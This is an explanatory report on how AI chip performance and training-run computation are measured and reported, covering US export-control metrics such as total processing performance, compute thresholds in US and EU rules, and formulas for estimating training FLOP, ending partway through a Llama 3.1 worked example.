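# Technical standards and reporting requirements for AI hardware and training runs

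## What is there to standardise, and why?

Developers make large AI models by running a very large number of calculations on specialised chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the fastest of these chips, and since 2023 several governments have written or proposed rules for models based on how much computation was used to make them. Technical standards would give these measurements the same meaning everywhere by setting agreed methods for stating a chip's speed, adding up the computation used to make a model, and reporting on the model. No agreed specification yet covers all three. The word "compute" needs some care, because people in the field use it for both the hardware and the calculations done on it.

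### Chips, clusters and training runs

An accelerator is a chip built to quickly do the matrix arithmetic of AI, which involves multiplying large grids of numbers. The best-known kind is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, which engineers first designed for drawing computer graphics. Researchers began to train AI systems on GPUs around 2010 to 2012, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the present era of AI to that step. GPUs sit in the middle of a spectrum from general-purpose processors to circuits customised for a single algorithm. A rule about accelerators has to draw a line on that spectrum, and the line may soon become outdated. For example, the US export controls exempted gaming chips, but the paper warns that consumer chips are growing powerful enough for the uses the controls aimed to prevent.

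A cluster is a group of accelerators that work together as a single system. The accelerators could be in different places, but in practice operators put thousands of them in one large data centre because moving data over long distances wastes time.

A training run is the process of setting a model's parameters by computation over data. The parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that determine what the model produces for a given input. The longest run, pre-training, uses a large and varied dataset to give the model its general abilities. Shorter runs such as fine-tuning, which trains the model further on material for a particular task, have usually needed far less computation. Once the model is in use, it produces each answer through a small calculation known as inference. One inference takes very little computation compared with a training run, but a popular model performs so many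 of them that inference already took up most AI computation when Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024. Heavy use of a data centre therefore doesn't prove that anyone is training a model there.

The basic unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures its speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, likens the amount to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed.

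A cluster might have 10,000 accelerators, each with a peak performance (highest theoretical speed) of 10^15 FLOP/s. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that peak, a share that engineers call utilisation, the cluster works at 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so a month's run comes to roughly 10^25 FLOP. Half as many chips would take two months to reach the same total. A rule about speed would treat the two clusters differently, while a rule about total computation would treat the two resulting models alike.

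Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, used both units. It required reporting for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and for clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running continuously at 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the threshold for models.

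Neither unit means much without a precision, the number of bits that the chip uses for each number. An operation on 8-bit numbers needs fewer hardware resources than one on 64-bit numbers, and developers often accept the less precise format because the chip can then do more operations per second. Many training runs mix several precisions. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) points out that a count of floating-point operations per second does not show these differences. Some AI arithmetic uses whole numbers instead of floating-point numbers, so lawyers often refer to "integer or floating-point operations".

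### Standards, duties and triggers

A technical standard is an agreed definition or method, such as a procedure for counting the operations in a training run. A standard does not by itself require anyone to report anything. A reporting requirement is a duty to disclose information, such as a developer's duty to tell a regulator that it is training a model of a certain size. A compute threshold is the amount of computation or the processing speed above which such a duty applies.

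*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by the state's governor, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule. The regulator compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Such rules are common in other fields. US banks with at least $250 billion in total consolidated assets face closer supervision, and a children's product may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead in any part that a child can reach. But these rules depend on methods for measuring the quantity. Accountants had settled how to consolidate a bank's assets before anyone wrote the banking rule, and the lead limit is only as reliable as the laboratory method used to measure lead.

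There is no settled method for counting training computation, so two honest counts for the same model can lead to different reporting duties. Suppose a law requires a report on every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and another 2 × 10^24 on fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. If only pre-training counts, the developer doesn't have to report the model. If everything counts, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and it does. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, estimates of training compute typically cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

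Inconsistent counting undermines the reports as well as the trigger for reporting. If two developers each report 3 × 10^25 FLOP but have counted different things, the regulator cannot compare their figures.

Bommasani and colleagues expect that without substantial agreement on how to measure a quantity, rules based on it may stall while the parties argue about specifics. They also describe an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and few visibly complied. A shared method of counting would not fix this by itself, but it would give outsiders something to check. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor who notices that an organisation has more computing power than it reported for the project under audit, and asks where the rest went. The auditor can only compare the two figures if they use the same definitions.

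### Why regulators chose computation

Most AI-specific thresholds up to early 2025 were based on training computation, for largely practical reasons. Regulators could instead have used the size of the developer, the model's performance on tests of dangerous skills, or the number of people who use it.

The plainest reason is that computation can be counted. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to track. Chips are physical goods with numerical specifications, and cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour. Anyone who knows the hours, the type of chip and the utilisation rate can estimate the total computation fairly well, as in the example above.

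Developers also know roughly how much computation a training run will use before it begins, because they work it out from the model's design and the amount of training data when they draw up the budget. Test results are available only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. Early knowledge matters because some duties have to start before training ends. A government can hardly require a developer to guard a model against theft during training if neither of them can tell until afterwards whether the rule applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that providers can know before training ends whether they will cross its computation threshold, because they allocate computing resources in advance.

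A large training run is hard to hide because it occupies thousands of accelerators in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. A seller can refuse to deliver a chip, which nobody can do with an algorithm that is already public. A handful of companies dominate the main steps of production, including chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest circuit patterns. Sastry and colleagues call these properties detectability, excludability and supply chain concentration, and together with quantifiability they form the core of their case for governing AI through computing power. The largest runs are also so expensive that a rule starting at their scale leaves universities and small firms alone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put the cost of developing GPT-4 at "much more" than $100 million.

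Computation is worth measuring because it has tracked models' capabilities rather well. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's prediction errors fall as developers increase computation, data and the number of parameters together. Developers acted on these findings, and the computation used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

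The link between training compute and practical skills is looser. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which counts a nearly correct answer as a failure. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* sensibly replies that all-or-nothing outcomes are often what matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. On either view, total training compute gives a regulator a rough idea of how capable a model is but is a poor guide to its particular skills.

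Tests that measure skills directly have more problems than the count of operations. Scores shift with small changes in the wording of a question and rise if test questions appeared in the training data. Developers choose among competing tests, none of which the field has adopted as its standard. A poor score does not prove that the model lacks the skill, since better prompting may reveal it later. Company size is no better as a measure, because firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI may count as small by headcount, while a threshold on staff or revenue would include large companies from other industries that are only trying AI out. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training computation works best as an initial filter that takes little effort to apply, and that it should not be used alone, given its limits as a proxy for risk.

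### The missing standard

Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". Several of the same people, including Sastry and Miles Brundage, had been more cautious four years earlier. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which grew out of an April 2019 workshop, reported that there was "no standard method for measuring and reporting compute usage". Research papers often gave a figure for the computation behind a model, but readers had to do extra work to compare these figures, and some researchers inferred the totals themselves to make them comparable.

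Their explanation was partly technical. Developers mix precisions within a run. They spread the work over different kinds of chip, which do different amounts of computation in an hour. They also start from models someone else has trained, and it is unclear whether the earlier computation belongs in the new total. MLPerf, an industry effort to benchmark AI hardware, had begun to standardise some calculations for inference, but training remained especially hard to account for.

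"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) recommended that one or more AI laboratories account for the computing power used in a single project in as much detail as possible, then report whether others might adopt the method. It did not propose making such detailed accounting compulsory for everyone, because the work costs money and might be feasible only for simple projects. It also left open who should see the results, since companies have trade secrets to protect and government laboratories have security to consider. Its main reason for optimism was that a growing share of AI work runs in very large cloud data centres, so a small number of operators could spread a good practice widely.

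The two papers are easier to reconcile than they look. It is easy to count chip-hours and to get within a small factor of the true total, but there is no convention for which hours to include, whose hours to include, and at what precision. This hardly matters for a model at ten times the threshold, because any reasonable convention would put it above the threshold. It matters a good deal for a model close to the threshold, and for anyone who wants to compare or check reports.

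The gap remained when Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, surveyed the technical work that AI policy lacked. They take no position on whether governments should use the tools they discuss. Their open problems include gaps in all three things a complete set of standards would have to cover: the chip, the measurement and the report.

- **The chip.** Nobody had settled which properties make a chip suitable for AI work: its raw speed, the size and speed of its memory, or the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia's A800 showed what can follow. It complied with the US export controls of October 2022, could still perform complex AI tasks, and was a top seller in China until the US updated the controls a year later. A related unknown is how well a large number of weaker chips can replace a small number of strong ones with the same total speed.
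- **The measurement.** A modern model often comes out of several rounds of data preparation and training, and it was unclear which of them belong in the FLOP total. Reuel and colleagues also ask how to treat techniques such as quantisation, which stores numbers in fewer bits.
- **The report.** Developers already publish short descriptions of their models, known as model cards, but there was no agreement on what a standardised version should contain. Nor was there an established way for a developer to prove which chips had trained a model, and for how long, without giving away private data or trade secrets.

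Mistakes in one of these carry over to the next. A manufacturer may quote a higher peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic than for 16-bit. A developer who multiplies chip-hours by the 8-bit figure for a 16-bit run will overstate the total, and a regulator who sees only the reported total cannot detect the error.

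## How should a chip's performance be specified?

An accelerator has several peak speeds, one for each precision it supports, so a rule that limits speed must specify which one counts. US export law does this with a measure called total processing performance (TPP). TPP comes from classification 3A090, the entry for advanced chips on the export control list of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). US licensing and tariff rules issued in January 2026 also use TPP, so it is the closest thing to an official unit of chip performance.

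### Total processing performance

The text of 3A090 in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's daily journal of rules, gives this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the highest theoretical rate, in trillions per second, at which the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Matrix arithmetic consists almost entirely of this step. Chip makers by convention count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, which is why the formula has a factor of 2 and why 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the data sheet. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied, not that of the running total, which often has more bits. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs. If different precisions give different totals, the highest one applies.

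The large-server version of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, can perform up to about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Halving the bits to 8 doubles the speed to about 1,979 trillion operations per second, so the TPP (1,979 × 8) is almost exactly the same.

A limit set only in operations per second doesn't adjust for precision, as TPP does. The 2023 US reporting threshold for clusters, 10^20 operations per second, corresponds to about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision but only about 50,500 at 8-bit. The owner of 70,000 H100s could have argued that the cluster was above or below the threshold. In TPP, the same cluster comes to about 1.1 billion at both precisions. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, mentions TPP beside FLOP and FLOP/s as a possible unit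 for such limits. TPP is also easy to add up. Applicants for a licence to export AI chips have to state a total, which they find by summing the TPP of each chip, according to the copy of the export regulations on CustomsMobile. A US rule of November 2026 on remote access to data centres sets its limit at 12 million aggregate TPP. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch figure repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

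The correction for bit length works only where speed doubles as the bits halve. The H100 does about 67 trillion 64-bit matrix operations per second, which would give a TPP of only 4,300. A chip with a lot of extra circuitry for 4-bit arithmetic would have a high TPP that exaggerated its value for 16-bit training. Taking the highest figure makes sense for export control, because a buyer can choose whichever precision suits the chip best. But nobody can convert a TPP back into a 16-bit speed without knowing which precision produced it.

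Some accelerators can also double their apparent speed by skipping multiplications by zero, if the zeros follow a fixed pattern, such as two in every four neighbouring values. Makers call the resulting figure the sparse peak and the ordinary one the dense peak. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists the sparse figures, with a footnote. The sparse peak for 16-bit arithmetic is 1,979 trillion operations per second, which is also the dense peak for 8-bit arithmetic. Multiplying the 16-bit figure on the data sheet by 16 gives a TPP of almost 32,000, twice the correct value. BIS counts only dense arithmetic, which is the better choice for training because most training runs don't produce zeros in the required pattern.

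3A090 uses the highest speed that the manufacturer claims for the chip in its own literature. Anyone with the brochure can therefore work out the measure, but a manufacturer with a chip close to a threshold has a reason to choose the claimed speed carefully.

### Performance density and the current thresholds

Buyers can get around a limit on each chip's TPP by using more, smaller chips. BIS therefore adds a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes only logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the processing) made with non-planar transistors, the raised kind used in advanced processes. A designer therefore can't lower the density by adding a large piece of older silicon to the package.

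The classification has two groups, and a chip belongs to one of them if it meets both conditions in any row.

| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The H100 has a die of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19, far above every limit. The density test makes more difference to slower chips. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 on a die of 200 square millimetres has a density of 8 and falls into group a. With the same TPP on 800 square millimetres, its density is 2 and it falls into neither group. Ten of either chip would roughly match one H100 in TPP, but ten of the larger ones take 8,000 square millimetres of advanced silicon. In effect, BIS lets buyers have the computing power if they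 buy it in this wasteful form.

Both groups exclude chips below 4,800 TPP that are not designed or marketed for data centres. This exemption covers most gaming chips, but it depends partly on how a company advertises its product. Exporters of some chips in the lower group can use an exception that requires them to notify the government first, an arrangement that Mondaq (2023) calls a "gray zone".

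A factory that makes chips to other companies' designs may not know their TPP. Since 2025, such factories have had to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs to 3A090.a. A data sheet or signed statement from an approved or authorised designer can overcome the presumption. Alternatively, the factory or an approved packaging company could attest that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Transistor count is a crude substitute for TPP, but the factory can estimate it without trusting the customer, by multiplying the die's area by the transistor density of its process. The National Law Review (2026) reports that BIS withdrew this alternative in November 2026 for designers in listed countries, including China, who now generally need approval or authorisation.

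### Memory, links and power

TPP measures only arithmetic. A chip also has to fetch numbers from memory and exchange results with other chips, and delays in either can leave the arithmetic units idle.

Memory capacity determines how much of a model fits on one chip. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, occupies 70 gigabytes (GB) and fits into the H100's 80 GB. Training the same model takes far more memory, because the chips also have to hold a correction for each parameter and running averages of earlier corrections. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 GB. That would fill 14 H100s, not counting the data that passes through the model.

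Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. It matters most for inference, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a conventional model needs all its parameters for each one. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 GB. The H100 can read 3,350 GB per second, so it can read the whole model about 48 times a second, and a single user would get at most about 48 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 140 billion, which the chip could do 14,000 times a second at its 8-bit peak. The arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

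Operators reduce the effect of slow memory by handling requests in batches, so that one reading of the parameters serves many users. Each request also needs some memory of its own, so memory capacity limits the batch size. *LIMINAL* (2025), a modelling study of inference hardware, considers batches of up to 64 requests, or fewer where the memory fills up first. The bandwidth on the data sheet is a maximum, and *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a chip specialised in generating tokens, reports that current systems use their bandwidth inefficiently, particularly with small batches. Slow memory affects training less, because the chip applies each parameter it reads to thousands of tokens at once, so peak speed is the better guide to training performance.

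Peak speed has also grown faster than memory bandwidth. Between Nvidia's A100 of 2020 and its B200 of 2024, peak 16-bit speed rose about sevenfold and memory bandwidth about fourfold, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). A buyer who compared the two chips by TPP would expect seven times as many tokens from small batches but might get only four times as many. Groq and Cerebras, two American chip companies, depart from this pattern by keeping the model's parameters in SRAM, a fast kind of memory on the processor itself. Groq's chip reads its SRAM at about 80,000 GB per second but holds only hundreds of megabytes, so a large model needs many chips.

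Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with the rest of the system. In a large training run, thousands of chips each work on part of the data or part of the model and must combine their results at every step. Inference also needs fast links when a model is too big for one chip. *LIMINAL* limits the number of chips that can share a single layer of the model to 128, because combining results across more would take too long. Part of that time is latency, which a bandwidth figure doesn't capture.

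Power limits performance more directly, since a chip that reaches its power limit can no longer sustain its peak speed. The H100 draws up to 700 watts. A stated power figure also helps outsiders estimate how many chips a building could hold. Koopmanschap and Barten equate a 10-megawatt facility with about 10,000 H100s. That is a kilowatt per chip, which leaves about 300 watts per chip for everything else in the building.

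### Redesigned chips: the A800, H800 and H20

The US government learned the importance of these other quantities from its own rules. Under the original 3A090 of October 2022, a chip needed a licence only if it reached an early version of today's 4,800 limit and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more. A maker could therefore take a chip out of the classification by reducing either figure.

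Nvidia made the A800 for the Chinese market with the same arithmetic speed as the A100 but slower links, which exchanged data with other GPUs at 400 GB per second instead of 600. Similarly, the H800 was an H100 whose links ran at 400 GB per second instead of 900. Slower links delay the work only while chips are waiting for each other's results, and engineers can arrange much of the work so that chips calculate while the data is being transferred. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

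By then the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had dropped the interconnect condition. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that condition with the two groups based on TPP and performance density. Both redesigned chips had a TPP above 4,800, so they now needed a licence however slow their links were. Companies had also complained that only a few specialists could follow the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation.

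Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, came in just under the new thresholds. Its dense 16-bit peak of about 148 trillion operations per second gives a TPP of 2,368, against a limit of 2,400 in the lower group. On a die the size of the H100's, its density is about 2.9, against a limit of 3.2. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, but it launched with more memory (96 GB against 80) and more bandwidth (4,000 GB per second against 3,350). It could read the 70-billion-parameter model from memory 57 times a second, compared with the H100's 48. BIS had written its thresholds with training in mind. The H20 was much weaker for training than the H100, which the rule kept out of China, but somewhat better for producing text in small batches.

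Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* describes a December 2024 rule in which BIS extended its hardware controls beyond processors to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor in most accelerators. The rule sets a bandwidth limit of 2 GB per second per square millimetre of the memory package. It does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing, so the H20's memory was exempt. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and required one for any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Three months later it said it would grant the licences.

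### The 2026 rules for H200-class chips

The H200 is an even clearer example than the H20 of what TPP leaves out. It has the same TPP as the H100 but has 141 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China in return for a 25 per cent fee (JD Supra, 2026). The licensing rule followed on 15 January 2026.

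Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications to export a chip from the United States to China or Macau case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth (including HBM, a fast form of DRAM) is below 6,500 GB per second. Other applications still face a presumption of denial. Memory bandwidth thus affects how officials review an application, but TPP and performance density still define the two groups of processors in 3A090. The bandwidth figure excludes SRAM, so a chip like Groq's or Cerebras's could read its parameters many times faster than an H200 and still have a low total DRAM bandwidth.

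The applicant must state five specifications: TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity in the chip's package, and peak power consumption at maximum TPP. It must also explain any change to them since the chip model's launch, which would reveal an unannounced redesign. BIS defines interconnect bandwidth as the sum of the traffic in both directions over all the chip's inputs and outputs, excluding connections to other chips in the same package. The DRAM figure must include any DRAM traffic that this figure omits, so that all memory bandwidth is reported.

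A tariff that took effect on the same day has a looser definition. Its annex, which Gomsa (2026) reproduces, leaves out DRAM that the chip reaches over an interconnect and does not require anyone to count it elsewhere. The annex copies its definition of TPP from 3A090, including what looks like a typing error ("annual or brochure", presumably for "a manual or brochure"). It then imposes a 25 per cent duty, with many exemptions, on chips within two narrow ranges. One range, from 14,000 to 17,500 TPP and from 4,500 to 5,000 GB per second, fits the H200 so closely that it almost names the product. The H100 has the same TPP but falls outside the range because its memory is slower.

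The licensing rule also requires independent testing, which 3A090 lacks. Before each shipment leaves the United States, a third-party laboratory must confirm the exporter's statements. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in any party to the sale. It may test a representative sample, which it chooses itself.

BIS has not prescribed a test method, which is a weakness for TPP. The laboratory has to confirm that the chip's TPP is at or below the stated value, but TPP is a theoretical maximum that chips do not reach in practice. Suppose an exporter states a TPP of 20,000 and the true value is 22,000. If the test program achieves 80 per cent of the peak, the laboratory measures the equivalent of 17,600 and the chip seems to comply. A sound check would have to start from the number of arithmetic units and their highest clock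 speed, and laboratories would need an agreed procedure for establishing both.

### Peak figures and measured performance

The industry measures what accelerators achieve in practice with MLPerf Training, a set of tests run by MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers. Participants train a given model on a given dataset, and their result is the time it takes to reach a set level of quality. In the "closed" division, everyone must use an equivalent model and training method so that the results compare hardware and software, while the "open" division allows other approaches. Because training starts from random values, some runs finish faster by chance, so participants repeat the test, discard the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest. They also publish their code and review one another's submissions.

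MLPerf handles precision better than any peak figure can, because participants may choose a low precision but gain from it only if the model still reaches the required quality. In the round that MLCommons published in November 2025, Nvidia used 4-bit arithmetic for part of the work and completed the largest test, based on Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, in ten minutes on 5,120 Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100. With 2,560 of them, it took just under 19 minutes. Doubling the number of chips exactly doubled the aggregate TPP but made training only about 1.9 times as fast, even though Nvidia, which knows the hardware best, ran the test.

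Benchmark results would make a poor legal threshold because they describe a whole system, including its links and software, and software improves. In the year to June 2024, Nvidia sped up an MLPerf test based on GPT-3 by 27 per cent on the same number of H100s. A chip that was legal to export when it was made could therefore cross a limit based on measured performance a year later without any physical change. Participation in MLPerf is also voluntary, and a maker that wanted to keep a chip below a limit would have little reason to tune it. Peak performance suits a legal threshold better because it is fixed once the design is finished, though measured performance is more useful for estimating how much computation a cluster can deliver in practice.

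### A model data sheet

A standard data sheet would therefore need both kinds of figure. The five specifications in the January 2026 licensing rule are a good start, but they leave out speed at each precision, die area, on-chip memory and any measured result. Besides the chip's identity and security functions, the sheet would need the fields below, which use the server version of the H100 as an example.

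| Field | H100 example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact product and version | H100 SXM, 80 GB | Chips sold under one name can differ; the H100 on a plug-in card has a lower peak speed and slower memory. |
| Dense peak speed at every precision | 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit; 1,979 trillion at 8-bit | Anyone who works out a run's computation from chip-hours needs the speed for the precision of that run. |
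| Sparse peak speed, in a separate field | 1,979 trillion at 16-bit; 3,958 trillion at 8-bit | Mistaking it for the dense figure doubles the result. |
| TPP, with the precision that produces it | About 15,800, at 16-bit or 8-bit | Export rules use TPP, and the precision lets a reader recover the speed behind it. |
| Applicable die area and performance density | 814 square millimetres; about 19 | Density brings small, efficient chips under the rules, and the area lets others check the division. |
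| Memory capacity | 80 GB | It determines which models fit on a chip and how many requests it can handle together. |
| Memory bandwidth, with DRAM and on-chip memory apart | 3,350 GB per second for DRAM | It limits the speed of inference, and a DRAM figure alone misrepresents chips that rely on SRAM. |
| Interconnect bandwidth, both directions, for each type of link | 900 GB per second to other GPUs; 128 GB per second to the host computer | It affects how well many chips work together, and a single total would hide which links are slow. |
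| Peak power at maximum TPP | Up to 700 watts | It shows whether the chip can sustain its peak, and helps to relate a building's power supply to the number of chips inside. |
| Measured performance, with the test, software version and number of chips | An MLPerf Training result | It shows how much of the peak a real system delivers; without the details nobody can repeat the test. |
| Test record and history of changes | Laboratory, method, sample, date and any revised specifications | It separates confirmed values from the maker's claims and reveals a redesign under an old name. |

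## How is the compute of a training run measured?

Developers usually estimate the total computation of a training run instead of metering it. They can calculate it from the speed of the chips and the time they ran, or from the number of operations the model needs for each token of training data. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out both methods for developers who need to check whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. The main threshold is 10^25 FLOP, above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

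### The hardware method

The Commission's first formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the total in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak performance of each chip in FLOP/s, and U the average utilisation. One of the annex's examples is an image generator trained for 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100, which is 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds (N × L). With a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

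If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. For a run on several types of chip, the annex averages their peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type. This works only if all types reach the same utilisation. Suppose 1,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s run at 40 per cent utilisation, and 1,000 slower chips with a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s run at 60 per cent. Together they deliver 5.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but the averages (a peak of 6.5 × 10^14 and a utilisation of 50 per cent) give 6.5 × 10^17, which is 12 per cent too high. Calculating the compute for each type separately is safer.

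Utilisation is the hardest of the four quantities to establish. Logs and invoices show the chip-hours, and the data sheet gives the chip's peak performance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), puts typical utilisation for language models at 20 to 60 per cent. An outsider who knew only the other three quantities could therefore misestimate the compute by a factor of up to three.

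The term "utilisation" is also ambiguous, and the annex does not define it. Monitoring software often reports "GPU utilisation" as the share of time in which a chip is doing anything. This can be close to 100 per cent while the chip does arithmetic at 40 per cent of its peak rate, so a developer who put it into the formula would get more than double the correct total. Erben and colleagues use model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which is the rate at which the chips do the calculations the model needs, divided by their theoretical peak rate.

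### The architecture method

A model makes two passes over its training data. In the forward pass it predicts each next token, and in the backward pass the training software works out how to change every parameter to improve the prediction. The Commission multiplies the number of such double passes by the operations in each. For large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters for every token, this comes to approximately:

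C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

The factor of 6 comes from the matrix arithmetic. Nearly every parameter is a weight in a matrix, and the forward pass performs one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. A layer with three inputs and two outputs has six weights, so its forward pass takes about 12 operations per token.

The backward pass requires two calculations in each layer. One finds how much each weight contributed to the error, so that the software can adjust the weight. The other finds how much each input contributed, so that the software can adjust the layer before it. Each calculation is a matrix multiplication of the same size as the one in the forward pass, with two operations per weight. The backward pass therefore takes four operations per parameter, and both passes together take six. A model with a billion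 parameters needs about six billion operations for every token of training data.

D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. In one of the Commission's examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

Before a run, this formula is easier to apply than the hardware method because it needs no forecast of utilisation. But checking the result requires the model's size and the amount of training data, which many companies keep secret. Erben and colleagues consider chip-hours and utilisation less sensitive, which is one reason they prefer the hardware method for regulation.

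### Where the factor of six fails

A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups ("experts") and uses only a few groups for each token. P should then be the number of active parameters, those used to process a given token. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold, while counting all of them gives 3.6 × 10^25, well above it. Erben and colleagues count active parameters, as does *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data that estimates the compute of a dozen open models. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, which is correct for dense models. It limits the formula to those models, so developers of mixture-of-experts models have to work out their own version.

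Long contexts add work that does not depend on the number of parameters. The context is the text that a model can take into account at once, and the part of the model known as attention relates each token to the earlier ones. For each earlier token, every layer performs about 4d operations in the forward pass and 12d in both passes, where d is the model's width, the number of values that represent a token inside the model. On average, half the context comes before any given token. With s for the context length, attention therefore adds 6 × d × s operations per token in each layer. A standard model has about 12 × d^2 parameters per layer, which account for 72 × d^2 operations. Dividing one by the other gives the extra work as a share of the basic count:

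s ÷ (12 × d)

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has a width of 16,384. Attention adds about 4 per cent to the compute with a context of 8,192 tokens and about 67 per cent with a context of 131,072.

The Commission tries to exclude such cases in a footnote, which limits the formula to models with far more parameters than one twelfth of the context length in tokens. By the calculation above, the comparison should use the model's width instead of its number of parameters, and the Commission appears to have confused the two. For a context length of 131,072 tokens, the threshold is about 11,000. Every modern language model has far more parameters than that, so the test as written does not exclude any of them.

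Developers sometimes leave part of a model "frozen" during training, for example when they attach an image reader to a finished language model. The software still has to pass errors back through the frozen parameters but does not adjust them, which saves two of the six operations, so Erben and colleagues count four for each frozen parameter. If a model has 100 billion parameters and the developer trains only one billion of them, the compute per token falls from 600 billion operations to 402 billion. It falls further if the frozen part comes before everything that the developer is training, because errors don't have to pass through it and only the two forward operations remain.

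Very low-bit parameters are harder to account for. BitNet, an experimental design, stores each weight in about one bit, so chips can replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor could fall from 6 to 0.16, based on the energy used by a multiplication and an addition, which is 7.66 picojoules at 16 bits and 0.20 for the BitNet equivalent. This comparison is a good measure of electricity use but not of operations. If additions count as operations, removing every multiplication would only halve the factor, to 3. Erben and colleagues also advise counting the operations that the chips actually perform, which is a better method for such models than using the 0.16 factor.

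### Llama 3.1 405B, counted both ways

Meta published enough about its largest Llama 3.1 model for outsiders to try both methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. The architecture method yields 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, which agrees with Meta's figure of 3.8 × 10^25.

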